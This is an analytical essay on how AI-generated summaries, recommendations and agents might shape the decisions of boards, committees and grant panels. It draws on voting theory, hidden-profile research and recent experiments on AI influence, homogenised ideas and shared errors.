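This study is unusual in measuring a real collective outcome, and the size of the effect is plausible because a slightly more generous review should matter little for an excellent or terrible paper and somewhat more for a borderline one. But nobody assigned the reviewers to use AI, so haste could explain the result. A reviewer in a hurry might both use a chatbot and give a kinder score to avoid an argument with the authors. The study also covers models now several generations old.

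A year later the same conference ran a randomised trial, which removes that problem. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for instance where a criticism was vague or rude. Of those who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, which grew by 80 words on average. Independent readers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

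So AI did change the material the decision-makers had, apparently for the better. But the system commented on reviews people had already written, whereas the packaging board's system would summarise the evidence before anyone had formed an opinion. The trial's main results are also about the quality of the reviews, not which papers were accepted. A panel that gave its reviewers AI summaries of the submissions might see quite different effects.

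### From one reader to a majority

A brief's effect on a board's vote depends on how the directors already lean, as well as on how far it moves each reader. Suppose seven directors decide independently, each with a 50% chance of favouring the purchase, and the majority wins. The board then approves it half the time. If a slanted brief raises each director's chance to 60%, the board's approval rate rises by 21 points to 71%, because small shifts in the same direction add up across seven people. But if each director starts at 80%, the same ten-point increase raises the board's approval rate by only three points, from about 97% to nearly 100%.

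Directors influence each other's judgments when they talk before a vote, which could shrink or enlarge the effect. The experiments on framing and writing suggestions did not measure this because they tested people one at a time.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played both the human members and the AI adviser. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale, read another member's rating and reasons (and, in some runs, the AI's answer), and then rated the statement again. This continued for seven rounds. The researchers instructed the adviser to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and varied how much information it had about the person.

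An adviser that took sides had more influence when it knew the person's profile. A neutral adviser had considerably more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, arguably because similar people would otherwise have kept reinforcing one another's views. If real boards behaved this way, a neutral AI summary would most influence directors who already thought alike, and might do them good.

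Grisold and Schneider set out to produce a hypothesis, and this is a useful one, but it is not evidence about boards. The program placed every AI answer directly in the simulated person's memory, so nobody could skip it, forget to read it or distrust it because of an earlier bad experience. The groups also only rated statements and never had to reach a decision.

A proper test of the claim would need real groups, real documents and a vote. Researchers could give each group of seven the same proposed purchase, with an archive too long to read in the time available, and randomly assign it one of three briefs. An AI system would write the first. An expert with unlimited time would produce the second by correcting the first brief's inventions, omissions, overstatements and framing. Human staff would write the third under an ordinary deadline. Comparing groups given the first and second briefs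 would show how the AI's faults affect decisions. Comparing the first and third would show the effect of replacing staff with AI, which is the choice companies actually face. Members would privately record their opinions after reading and again after talking, and say what they thought the others believed, so that researchers could see where any effect appeared or vanished.

The experiment would be large, because each group produces only one decision. Researchers would need about 170 groups for each brief to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of groups that approve, at the usual 5% significance threshold. With three briefs and seven people to a group, they would need about 3,570 people, fewer than took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. They would also have to repeat the experiment with several different purchases, since a result from a single archive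 might reflect one unusual summary. A grant agency could run the experiment more cheaply, because it already convenes many panels. It could have two panels judge the same proposals and give AI summaries to one of them at random.

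## Does AI narrow or widen the options a group considers?

A brief can be accurate and balanced and still leave out the option that most members would have chosen. The person who prepares the decision controls the agenda, and how much power this gives them depends on what the members want.

### Three inquiries and nine members

Suppose a parliamentary health committee has time for one inquiry. The possible topics are hospital waiting lists (A), care homes (B) and dentistry (C), and the nine members form three equal blocs.

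| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| Members 4, 5 and 6 | B | C | A |
| Members 7, 8 and 9 | C | A | B |

Six committee members prefer an inquiry into dentistry to one into waiting lists, six prefer waiting lists to care homes, and six prefer care homes to dentistry, so no inquiry can beat both of the others. If the committee votes on two of them and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins. A clerk who wants the care homes inquiry only has to hold it back until the second vote, because dentistry will beat waiting lists in the first and then lose to care homes.

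Leaving an option off the list works just as well. If dentistry is left off, the committee chooses waiting lists by six votes to three. The minutes record a comfortable majority, although six members would have preferred dentistry.

Members can protect themselves against the order of the votes by looking ahead. When dentistry enters last, members 1, 2 and 3 can work out that waiting lists, their favourite, would lose to dentistry, which they like least. They can vote for care homes in the first round instead, and care homes will go on to win. To do this, they have to know what the other six want. Tactical voting can't help them, though, if the option they need isn't on the list.

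### How far an agenda can take a group

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far this power extends in theory. He considered options that differ in at least two respects, as offers for the packaging company's competitor might differ in price and in the share of the business they cover. Each member has an ideal combination and prefers whichever option is closer to it. There is almost never an option that no other can beat in a majority vote, and without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to many other kinds of preference and showed that such a chain can end at an option that every member likes less than some alternative.

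Chairs can use the agenda to get whatever they want only under demanding conditions, which *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists. The chair must know everyone's preferences and be free to add as many options as necessary, in any order. The members must vote sincerely at each step, even between options they barely distinguish. British and American parliamentary procedure normally breaks one of these conditions by putting the status quo into the last vote, so nothing can pass unless a majority prefers it to doing nothing.

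Feld and colleagues also show that some groups are much harder to steer than others. They measure this with the *yolk*. If each member's ideal option is plotted as a point, the yolk is the smallest circle that intersects every line with at most half of the points on each side. When the yolk is small, the members have something close to a common centre. Moving them far from it takes an agenda that is impractically long or swings between very different proposals, and a board with an hour for the item won't accept either.

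AI could make it easier to meet one of the conditions, knowing what each director wants. A chief executive usually has only a rough idea of this. He would know much more if all seven directors rehearsed their questions with a company chatbot and he could read the logs. The Habermas Machine already predicts how each member of a group will rank a set of drafts, though it uses the predictions to find agreement. Using such predictions to plan the order of votes is only a possibility so far, but it is a good reason to keep directors' private queries away from management.

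### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda influence on a real group, a large flying club to which they belonged, before they tested it in the laboratory. The club was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members still disagreed strongly about those. An agenda divides the options into groups that members adopt or eliminate step by step, and Plott and Levine thought the choice of groups would affect which fleet survived. The packaging board might similarly reach different decisions depending on whether it voted first on growing by acquisition or on spending £80 million this year.

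Plott (1986) reports in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that one member of the club had designed the agenda to produce the fleet he liked best, and that none of the others knew. The club adopted the agenda and chose that fleet.

The club might have chosen the same fleet anyway, so the two researchers ran experiments. They replaced the aircraft with letters and promised each participant a different sum for each letter, known only to that participant. The sums roughly followed preferences that club members had reported in a questionnaire after the vote, with changes that made the outcome somewhat harder to control through the agenda. When the researchers changed the agenda but kept the payments the same, the groups' choices changed.

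Plott concluded that there is little doubt that agendas influence decisions in the laboratory, but that nobody can ever know whether the club's agenda decided its vote. To conclude that it did, one has to assume that the club members had similar preferences to the experimental participants and voted in the same way. The early experiments also severely restricted conversation among the participants, and according to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), nobody had yet worked out when an agenda matters this much.

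### One proposal, take it or leave it

Most boards accept or reject a single proposal rather than vote on a long series of alternatives. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation for public spending. Someone proposes an amount, and if the voters reject it, a fallback such as last year's budget applies.

Suppose the seven packaging directors agree on the facts this time and differ only over how much to invest in the competitor. Their ideal amounts are £0, £20 million, £30 million, £45 million, £60 million, £75 million and £80 million, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own figure. If the choice is between £80 million and nothing, the four directors whose ideal is above £40 million vote to buy, and the purchase passes by four to three. A £45 million stake would have beaten either option by five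 to two, but the directors could not choose it because nobody had put it in the paper.

An option that beats every other in a two-way vote is called a *Condorcet winner*. *No Way Out* (2025) summarises decades of theory as showing that agenda-setters can generally steer a group, but that under fairly natural conditions a Condorcet winner exists and wins under any agenda procedure. The stake is a Condorcet winner, so with all three options on the list the board would choose it in any order of voting. If the drafter leaves the stake off the list, the board loses that protection. For most groups, then, which options are on the list matters more than the order of the votes, and the practical question about AI is which options it adds or drops.

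### What language models recommend

There is good evidence that language models favour some options over others. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes tests the researchers ran for a Harvard Business Review article. They put seven strategic choices to seven leading models, 50 times each, and made the models choose one side. One choice was between offering something distinctive and competing on cost, and another was between using technology to replace workers and using it to help them.

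Nearly all the models favored distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. They split only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues call this shared leaning "trendslop" and attribute it to training on internet text, where business writers praise innovation far more often than supply chains. It could matter to the packaging company, since a maker of ordinary cardboard boxes may do best by making them cheaply.

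More careful prompting didn't help much. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, changes to the prompt moved its preference for distinctive products and for helping workers by less than 2%. The other five preferences moved by 22% on average, in either direction, mostly because of the order in which the two options were listed. Reversing the order made the favoured answer 19% less likely. The person who enters the options can therefore affect the system's advice by how they order them, probably without meaning to.

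The article treats an even split as neutral, but helping workers might be the better choice in most companies. I find it more worrying that the models' answers varied so little with the company's circumstances. Details about the company, which ranged from a technology start-up to a traditional builder, shifted the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average. A competent adviser's answers would vary more. Fortune (2026) suggested that AI advice might just be an old problem in a new medium, but the article doesn't report how human consultants would have answered the same questions.

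When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended doing both. A company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may achieve neither. If a board asked for a third alternative, "both" would lengthen its list of options without adding a new idea.

Romasanta and colleagues still recommend using language models to expand a list of options, and say the models are excellent at this. They may be right, but these tests can't show it, because the researchers wrote the options themselves. A model that almost always picks the fashionable strategy might still list the unfashionable one when asked for ten alternatives.

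### Longer lists and fewer ideas

AI can give each person more options while leaving the group with fewer. Suppose three directors each think of two alternatives to a proposed purchase, all different, so the board has six to consider. If they instead consult the same chatbot and each bring back the same four, every director has twice as many alternatives as before, but the board has only four in total.

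Experiments on creative work have found that people's ideas are more alike when they use AI. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more alike. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people solved small creative problems, such as inventing a toy from a brick and a fan. Those who used ChatGPT produced a less varied set of ideas than those who did not.

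Some evidence also comes from professional work. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues compared millions of research papers and found that scientists who used AI did well individually, but the range of topics they studied as a group narrowed. However, scientists choose AI partly because their topics have plenty of data, so the tools may not have caused all of the narrowing.

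AI's effect on a board's options depends partly on who lists them. If a deal team's leader would have thought of two alternatives on her own and a chatbot gives her four, the directors have a better set to choose from. They lose variety only if they used to contribute their own ideas and now bring the chatbot's. Across many companies, the same tool could do harm that no single board would notice. For example, fifty companies might all overlook the same supply contract.

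A grant agency should worry more, because its options come from hundreds of applicants. If many of them develop their proposals with the same few models, the panel may receive more polished applications that cover a narrower range of ideas. This can happen without anyone removing a proposal, and a panel that sees only this year's applications can't tell which ideas are missing.

The experiments so far don't show how large these effects are on boards. Inventing a toy in a few minutes is very different from working through a data room, where directors can find options in the documents. Newer models may also produce more varied ideas if someone asks for them. Still, the experiments give companies reason to take an easy precaution and have directors write down their own alternatives before anyone opens a chatbot.

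### When a prediction seems to close off a choice

Suppose the board's software predicts before the meeting that the directors will probably approve the purchase. Some directors may then stop taking the other options seriously, even though they are all still in the board paper. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies of something similar, with 1,305 people.

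The experiment used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Each participant could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. In comparison groups, a random device determined what the second box held.

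Between 41% and 45% of the people who thought an AI had predicted their choice gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only one of two boxes, compared with 15% to 26% in the comparison groups. They acted as if the AI could predict what they would do. In a later study, the AI predicted in each of five rounds that people would take both boxes, but 31% still took only one in the last round.

None of these studies used a real prediction. In the first, the program assumed that everyone would take one box, so the results show how people respond to a supposed forecast of their own behaviour. The participants also decided alone, and nobody has yet shown that a forecast has the same effect on a group of directors who can argue about it. The participants who took one box were not necessarily being foolish, since some philosophers think that choice is rational if the predictor is accurate.

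Predictions from human experts can have this effect too. Naito and Shirado also described imaginary situations, such as a job applicant deciding whether to attend another interview when an employer has supposedly predicted her answer. People made the choice equivalent to taking one box in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had. A company secretary who remarks that the board always approves such deals might therefore do as much harm as an AI's prediction. However, most forecasts in a board pack concern customers or prices, and these experiments provide little evidence about those.

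### If AI sets the agenda

Over two and a half years, a Canadian research team interviewed the chairs of 27 large companies listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange. They concluded that AI can weaken a chair's influence by taking over tasks that look clerical, and they call this *encroachment risk*. Peiris reports in *AI risky as corporate governance tool, USask-led team finds* that the finding surprised team member Devan Mescall, who had thought setting an agenda was mundane until the chairs explained how much judgment it took.

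The team published its results in the Harvard Business Review. *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* (Shein, 2025) quotes the example of a system that plans the agenda from the length of past discussions of each item. The packaging board's purchase has no such record, so the system might give it the same twenty minutes as the annual insurance renewal. A good chair would put it first and ask two directors beforehand what worried them. The researchers accept that AI may suggest an agenda, provided the chair makes the final decision.

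That is reasonable advice, but it is based on what chairs said about their own importance, and the team did not test any agenda set by AI. It also assumes that the chair's influence is worth protecting, which is not always in the other directors' interest. In a laboratory study of committees, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) found that chairs knew members would return favours and manipulated the agenda accordingly. This benefited chairs most when everyone could see how each member had voted. A director whose item is always left to the end of the meeting might prefer an agenda set by AI.

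### Asking AI to argue against every deal

Some boards use AI to challenge the proposal in front of them. The head of the software firm Diligent describes a director of an acquisitive company who asks a chatbot to argue against every acquisition, and says this spares boards an awkward argument because nobody in the meeting has to play devil's advocate. Birchall also mentions a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes at the company. Board Agenda's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* (2025) reports interviews with more than 50 chairs and other board leaders in 2024. Very few had made AI part of their board work, but a small group described promising uses, including testing assumptions during a discussion.

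These accounts don't record whether a board dropped or changed a deal as a result. Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tested a related use in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), in which groups made judgments with the help of an AI recommendation. A language model that argued against the recommendation showed some potential to help groups judge how far to rely on that recommendation. So an artificial critic can affect what a group does, at least in an experiment with short tasks and none of the participants' own money at stake.

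An AI system that raises objections may help less in a boardroom. If it objects to every deal, only the content of its objections can help the directors. "The largest customer may cancel, and nobody has asked it" is useful, but "Integration may take longer than planned" applies to almost every acquisition, and directors may stop reading after a year of such remarks. A system given only the board pack will tend to produce generic objections, because the pack doesn't include details such as the customer's cancellation clause.

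An argument against buying doesn't add an option either. It makes declining look better, but the £45 million stake is still missing from the options. To add one, the director would have to ask what else the company could do with the money, or ask for the best case for a particular alternative. Romasanta and colleagues suggest the second approach as a way to offset a model's preferences.

### Comparing the menus

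One experiment could test both RAND's warning about agenda control and the hope that AI will widen the range of options. Researchers could recruit forty deal teams, pair them by experience, and randomly choose one team in each pair to get an AI system. Every team would receive the same archive and deadline and write a list of options for a board.

People who didn't know which teams had used AI would then decide which options were the same under different names. Without that step, five ways of financing one purchase would count as five options. The researchers could report the average number of distinct options per team, and the total number of distinct options across the twenty teams in each group. If the AI teams averaged six options each but listed only fifteen different ones in total, while the other teams averaged three each but listed thirty in total, AI would have given each team more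 options but reduced the variety across teams.

Directors care most about whether the list included the option they would have chosen, and a count of options can't show that. The researchers could ask groups of seven experienced directors to rank every option that any team had found, work out which option, if any, would have beaten all the others, and check how often each side's lists had left it out. If the AI teams left it out more often, their longer lists would be of little use, but if they left it out less often, directors would have a good reason to want AI in the drafting, whatever its effect on the variety of ideas across the economy.

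## Does discussion correct AI influence or spread it?

If an AI-written summary misleads two of the seven packaging directors, both the legal view and the hopeful one rely on the other five to correct them. The five can do so only if they know something the summary left out or got wrong, and if all seven have read the same summary, they may not know it.

### Seven readers of one digest

Suppose the directors have to judge whether the big customer will stay. Each reviews the evidence alone and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so one director's error doesn't make another's more likely. If they then vote, the majority is right 87% of the time. The jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, gives the general rule that when voters choose between two answers and each does better than chance, the majority of a large enough group is almost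 certain to be right.

Now suppose that all seven directors adopt the verdict of a single AI digest, which is right 80% of the time. The board is then also right only 80% of the time, because all seven directors are wrong whenever the digest is wrong. The board is less accurate than before, even though each director is more accurate.

A lot depends on how many directors adopt the digest's verdict while the others keep judging for themselves.

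| Directors who adopt the digest's verdict | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 or more | 80% |

When one or two directors use the digest, the board does slightly better than without it, because those directors judge better and at least five others still judge independently. Once four directors use it, the digest determines the result of every vote. A board that only asks its directors whether they find the tool useful will miss this problem, because each user's own judgment has improved.

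The harm comes from directors sharing a source, whether or not that source is an AI system. If each of the seven directors followed a different system, each right 80% of the time and with unrelated mistakes, the majority would be right 97% of the time. If they all followed one lawyer who was also right 80% of the time, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, the same as with the digest.

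This calculation assumes that one of two answers is right, that directors vote for the answer they believe, that users copy the digest's verdict, and that nobody talks before voting. Even under these assumptions, sharing the digest beats independent judgment if the digest is right more than about 87% of the time, or if the directors are right less than 65% of the time on their own. Their accuracy could easily be that low on a technical point that none of them understands, such as how to value the competitor's pension debts. Sharing also does less harm if the directors' mistakes already overlap, perhaps because they have had similar careers and read the same board pack.

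### Different aids and different mistakes

The same trade-off appears when a group averages estimates instead of voting. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) explains it with the *diversity prediction theorem*. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three directors estimate the cost of merging the two companies' computer systems, and the true figure is £10 million.

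| | Estimates | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | £4m, £8m, £15m | 21.7 | 20.7 | 1 |
| All use one AI digest | £12m, £13m, £14m | 9.7 | 0.7 | 9 |

The digest more than halves the members' average squared error. But it also removes nearly all the spread, so the group's average moves from £9 million, which is nearly right, to £13 million.

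Atwell and Twyman tested what happens when people choose their own *decision aids*, which are prepared pieces of information, ways of interpreting it or rules of thumb. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the American inflation figure, and in the other, 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. Crowds whose members chose their aids were more accurate than crowds whose members received the same aids at random. They were more accurate because people used different aids and their errors partly cancelled out, not because people converged on the best aids.

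The participants in that 2023 work could choose from a range of separate aids. Seven directors who all use the same chatbot don't have that variety.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) examines a similar trade-off in cancer diagnosis, where an AI system helped some participants with part of the work. The table shows how often individual participants were right, how often their combined judgment was right, and how often it would have been right if their errors had been independent.

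| | Individuals | Combined judgment | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| AI help with the first 15 cases, none with the next 15 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| AI help in the training phase | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

Overlapping errors reduced group accuracy by about five percentage points among people without AI and by less than three among people who had AI help with the first 15 cases. That help made participants more accurate and their mistakes more varied, which counts against any simple claim that AI makes people err alike. Participants who had help in training also became more accurate, but their errors overlapped slightly more than those of people without AI. The percentages for independent errors are consistent with majority votes among three people, so the experiment measures what voting gains from varied mistakes but doesn't show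 what discussion would add.

### What only one member knows

Discussion should produce better decisions than voting alone when members tell each other what they know, but they often don't. For example, a grant panel of three reviewers might have money for one of two proposals. All three reviewers know proposal B's three merits: an experienced team, a clear plan and a low price. Proposal A has six merits of equal weight, but each reviewer knows only two of them.

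| | Merits of A she knows | Merits of B she knows | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | A large sample, a rare dataset | All three | B, 3–2 |
| Doctor | No existing treatment, hospitals ready to take part | All three | B, 3–2 |
| Patient representative | Patients helped design it, few side effects | All three | B, 3–2 |
| The panel together | All six | All three | A, 6–3 |

Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Together, the reviewers have the information they need to choose A, but none of them can see that from her own share. If they vote before discussing the options, B wins unanimously.

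Discussion may not change this, even if all three reviewers are honest. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any merit she knows. A merit that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up, since any of them can raise it, while a merit that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the panel will hear 2.0 of B's merits and 1.8 of A's, although A has twice as many.

In real groups, members also tend to share facts that support the option they already find appealing, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025). All three reviewers arrive favouring B, so they would probably mention A's merits even less often than the calculation suggests.

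Garold Stasser and William Titus started research on how groups pool unshared information with their 1985 paper, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. According to Han's summary of their result in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups whose information was split among members discussed considerably more shared than unique information, and were far less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the complete facts.

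However, researchers design these tasks to mislead. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), which gives such tasks to groups of language models, includes instructions for writing them. The shared facts should create a convincing but wrong first impression, which the hidden facts overturn only in combination. On an ordinary grant panel, the shared facts often point to the better proposal, and then dwelling on them does little harm. The research shows how badly a discussion can go wrong, but not how often real panels face this problem.

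### How a digest could reveal or bury proposal A

Suppose the three reviewers send their notes to the panel's secretary, who asks an AI system for a digest of the five most important points. If the system ranks points by how many reviewers raised them, B's three merits come first, and only two of A's six fit on the list. The digest favours B by three to two, as each reviewer did, but it looks like the whole panel's evidence. The doctor might otherwise have mentioned that hospitals were ready to take part, but may now assume that the system left this point out because it was minor.

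The secretary could instead ask for every distinct merit, listed once, with the name of the reviewer who reported it. The same system with the same notes would then produce a list that favours A by six to three, and the panel would know whom to ask about each point. But if the system is given only the application forms and A's merits aren't in them, neither request will help until somebody collects what the reviewers know and adds it to the material being summarised.

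Han studied that step in groups of language models. In Han's account, four kinds of rules turn private observations into a usable shared record. These rules determine who can see and report what, which reports count as evidence, how the record changes when new reports arrive, and how the person or system making the decision sees the record.

In one of Han's tests, 16 cards carried clues that together ruled out all but one of 12 possible answers. Each model saw a few cards and copied them into a standard form. The system checked each copy against its card and put the valid clues into one table, which another model used to choose the answer. The final answer was right in 26% of trials when three models saw two cards each, 96% when three models saw four cards each, and 100% when four models covered all 16 cards. The small models with the complete table scored 58 percentage points higher than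 a much larger model that received the same cards but no table.

In another test, closer to the problem of the shared digest, several reports repeated the same prominent but false clue. The error survived when the models voted or debated, because each repetition looked like further support. Checking the reports against the original record worked much better. If all three reviewers on the grant panel say that A's team is inexperienced, and they all got this from the same chatbot, the panel has one piece of evidence rather than three.

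Han doesn't claim that people behave like these models. In three other tests, one of the strongest models gained nothing from such rules because it could already organise the raw material itself. A grant panel with a very good AI system might therefore need a less structured digest. It would still need the doctor's notes, since no system can work out from the application forms alone that hospitals have privately agreed to take part.

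### When several advisers agree

People may take agreement among AI systems as a sign that the systems are right, and sometimes it is. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this in an online experiment with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

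Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on the income and dating tasks, but five were not significantly better than one. The most important result for a board is how often people kept a correct first answer when most of their three advisers were wrong, which is shown in the table.

| Task | All three advisers were wrong | Two were wrong and one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
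| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to stick to a correct answer, but also less willing to accept good advice. On the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct unanimous verdict 90% of the time, but to a correct two-to-one verdict only 46%. When five advisers split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

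The participants worked alone, so the experiment does not show what happens when colleagues argue. The advisers were also more alike than they might have seemed, because Tsuchiya and Baba drew them from a family of simple models trained on the same 500 cases. Similarly, if a director asks three chatbots about the big customer and gets the same answer from each, all three may have relied on the same sentence in the board pack.

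An adviser who gives reasons may have more influence than one who gives only an answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas. Some answered during a video call in which six actors agreed on an unusual answer. Others heard what they believed was an AI system give the same kind of answer, with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The "AI" was a recording, and these participants too were alone with their advisers. But AI digests usually contain reasons, so studies that test only a bare recommendation would be a poor measure of their influence.

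### Mixing people and AI agents

AI systems can also take part in the discussion. For *Competent but Rigid* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI, to rank three student essays. The AI had an equal vote, and a hidden human operator decided when it would ask or answer questions. The teachers valued its opinion but gave it a secondary role because it couldn't take in their arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. Today's systems can do both much better, so that reason for giving AI a secondary role has largely gone.

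In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the members at random and showed both partners the same ambiguous shape, built from geometric pieces. Each described it in a sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. The people knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. Chen and colleagues measured consensus by how close in meaning the final descriptions were, with a score of 1 meaning identical.

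| AI agents | People | Consensus at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few AI agents slightly strengthened agreement, a larger minority disrupted it, and a large majority restored it but with a different vocabulary. With three agents, the group described the shape much as people do, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the group shared words like "triangle" and "square", and the six people moved much further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. Those six also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

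The agents had two advantages. They began with similar descriptions because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds. The agents didn't need to persuade anyone, because people kept meeting partners who described the shape in much the same way and they benefited from matching those descriptions.

People did resist the agents' descriptions, at least in their ratings. After the game, participants looked back at nine rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. After adjustment for other factors, they rated descriptions almost half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. This preference reversed in the group with 18 agents, but that group had only six people. The ratings can't fully separate dislike of AI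 from dislike of dull descriptions, because a string of geometric terms may have made people suspect an AI.

Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding which members are AI removes a natural protection. A board with no AI member could lose the same protection. If three directors read out points that came from one chatbot, their colleagues hear three people agree and have no reason to resist. The colleagues would probably respond differently if each of the three disclosed the source.

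This is a single experiment, apparently with one session for each mix of people and agents, so a few unusual participants could have affected the pattern. When the researchers used a weaker model for the eight agents, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, so the results also depend on the model. More importantly for a board, the game had no right answer, so the experiment shows how AI agents can pull a group towards their wording but not whether the group would have caught a factual mistake.

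### Simulated discussions

Two recent simulations address what happens over several rounds of argument, but language models played all the people in both. In the simulation by Grisold and Schneider described earlier, a neutral AI adviser shifted the average rating on a five-point scale by about 0.07 points in mixed groups and 0.12 in groups of similar people. An adviser instructed to disagree shifted it by 0.12 points in mixed groups, or 0.21 if it was also given the person's background.

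These shifts are small and partly due to chance. The researchers counted movement in either direction as influence, so random differences between two runs would register even if the adviser had no effect. The groups of similar people also had four members, while the other groups had seven, which might explain some of the contrast.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented imaginary people and divided a budget among four priorities. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was told to write at greater length, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, perhaps because another model rewrote the draft budget after every turn. Instructions to argue more analytically made no detectable difference.

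If human discussions worked like this, a long and confident passage from a chatbot could persuade a group even when its argument was weak. A chair may have seen the same thing happen in meetings without AI. But agents that represent imaginary people in a budget exercise have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember that their earlier forecasts were wrong.

### When talking helps

Discussion is much more likely to correct an error if a member can prove it is one. A director who has found the clause that lets a big customer cancel can settle the question alone by showing the board the contract. If she only thinks the customer will leave, she has to persuade a majority, which is harder when an AI digest gives reasons for the opposite view.

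Discussion can correct a provable error only if somebody finds the evidence and mentions it. Suppose the digest leaves out the cancellation clause, and each director who reads the contracts has a 30% chance of spotting it. The table shows the chance that the clause comes up in the meeting.

| Directors who read the contracts | Half of those who spot the clause mention it | The chair asks everyone, and all who spotted it mention it |
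|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 92% |
| 2 | 28% | 51% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A good chair nearly doubles the odds when two directors have read the contracts, but can't help when none have. A longer discussion may then make things worse, because each director becomes more confident after hearing six others repeat that the customer base is stable, although all seven learned it from the same sentence.

Errors of judgment are harder to correct because no document settles them. To correct them, the group needs members who formed their views separately. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a modelling paper, points out that people who commit to a private judgment before they see AI advice can preserve evidence that the advice would otherwise replace. It also notes that early advice can supply knowledge they lack. A director who knows nothing about packaging contracts may commit to a bad guess,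 and would do better to read the digest first.

The order in which directors form their views also affects how much the chair can later learn about why they agree. If two directors agree that the customer will stay, they may each have concluded this from the contracts, they may both have read the same misleading digest, or one may have copied the other. Their final opinions look the same in all three cases. A record of what each director thought before reading the digest, and when she read it, would help the chair tell these cases apart.

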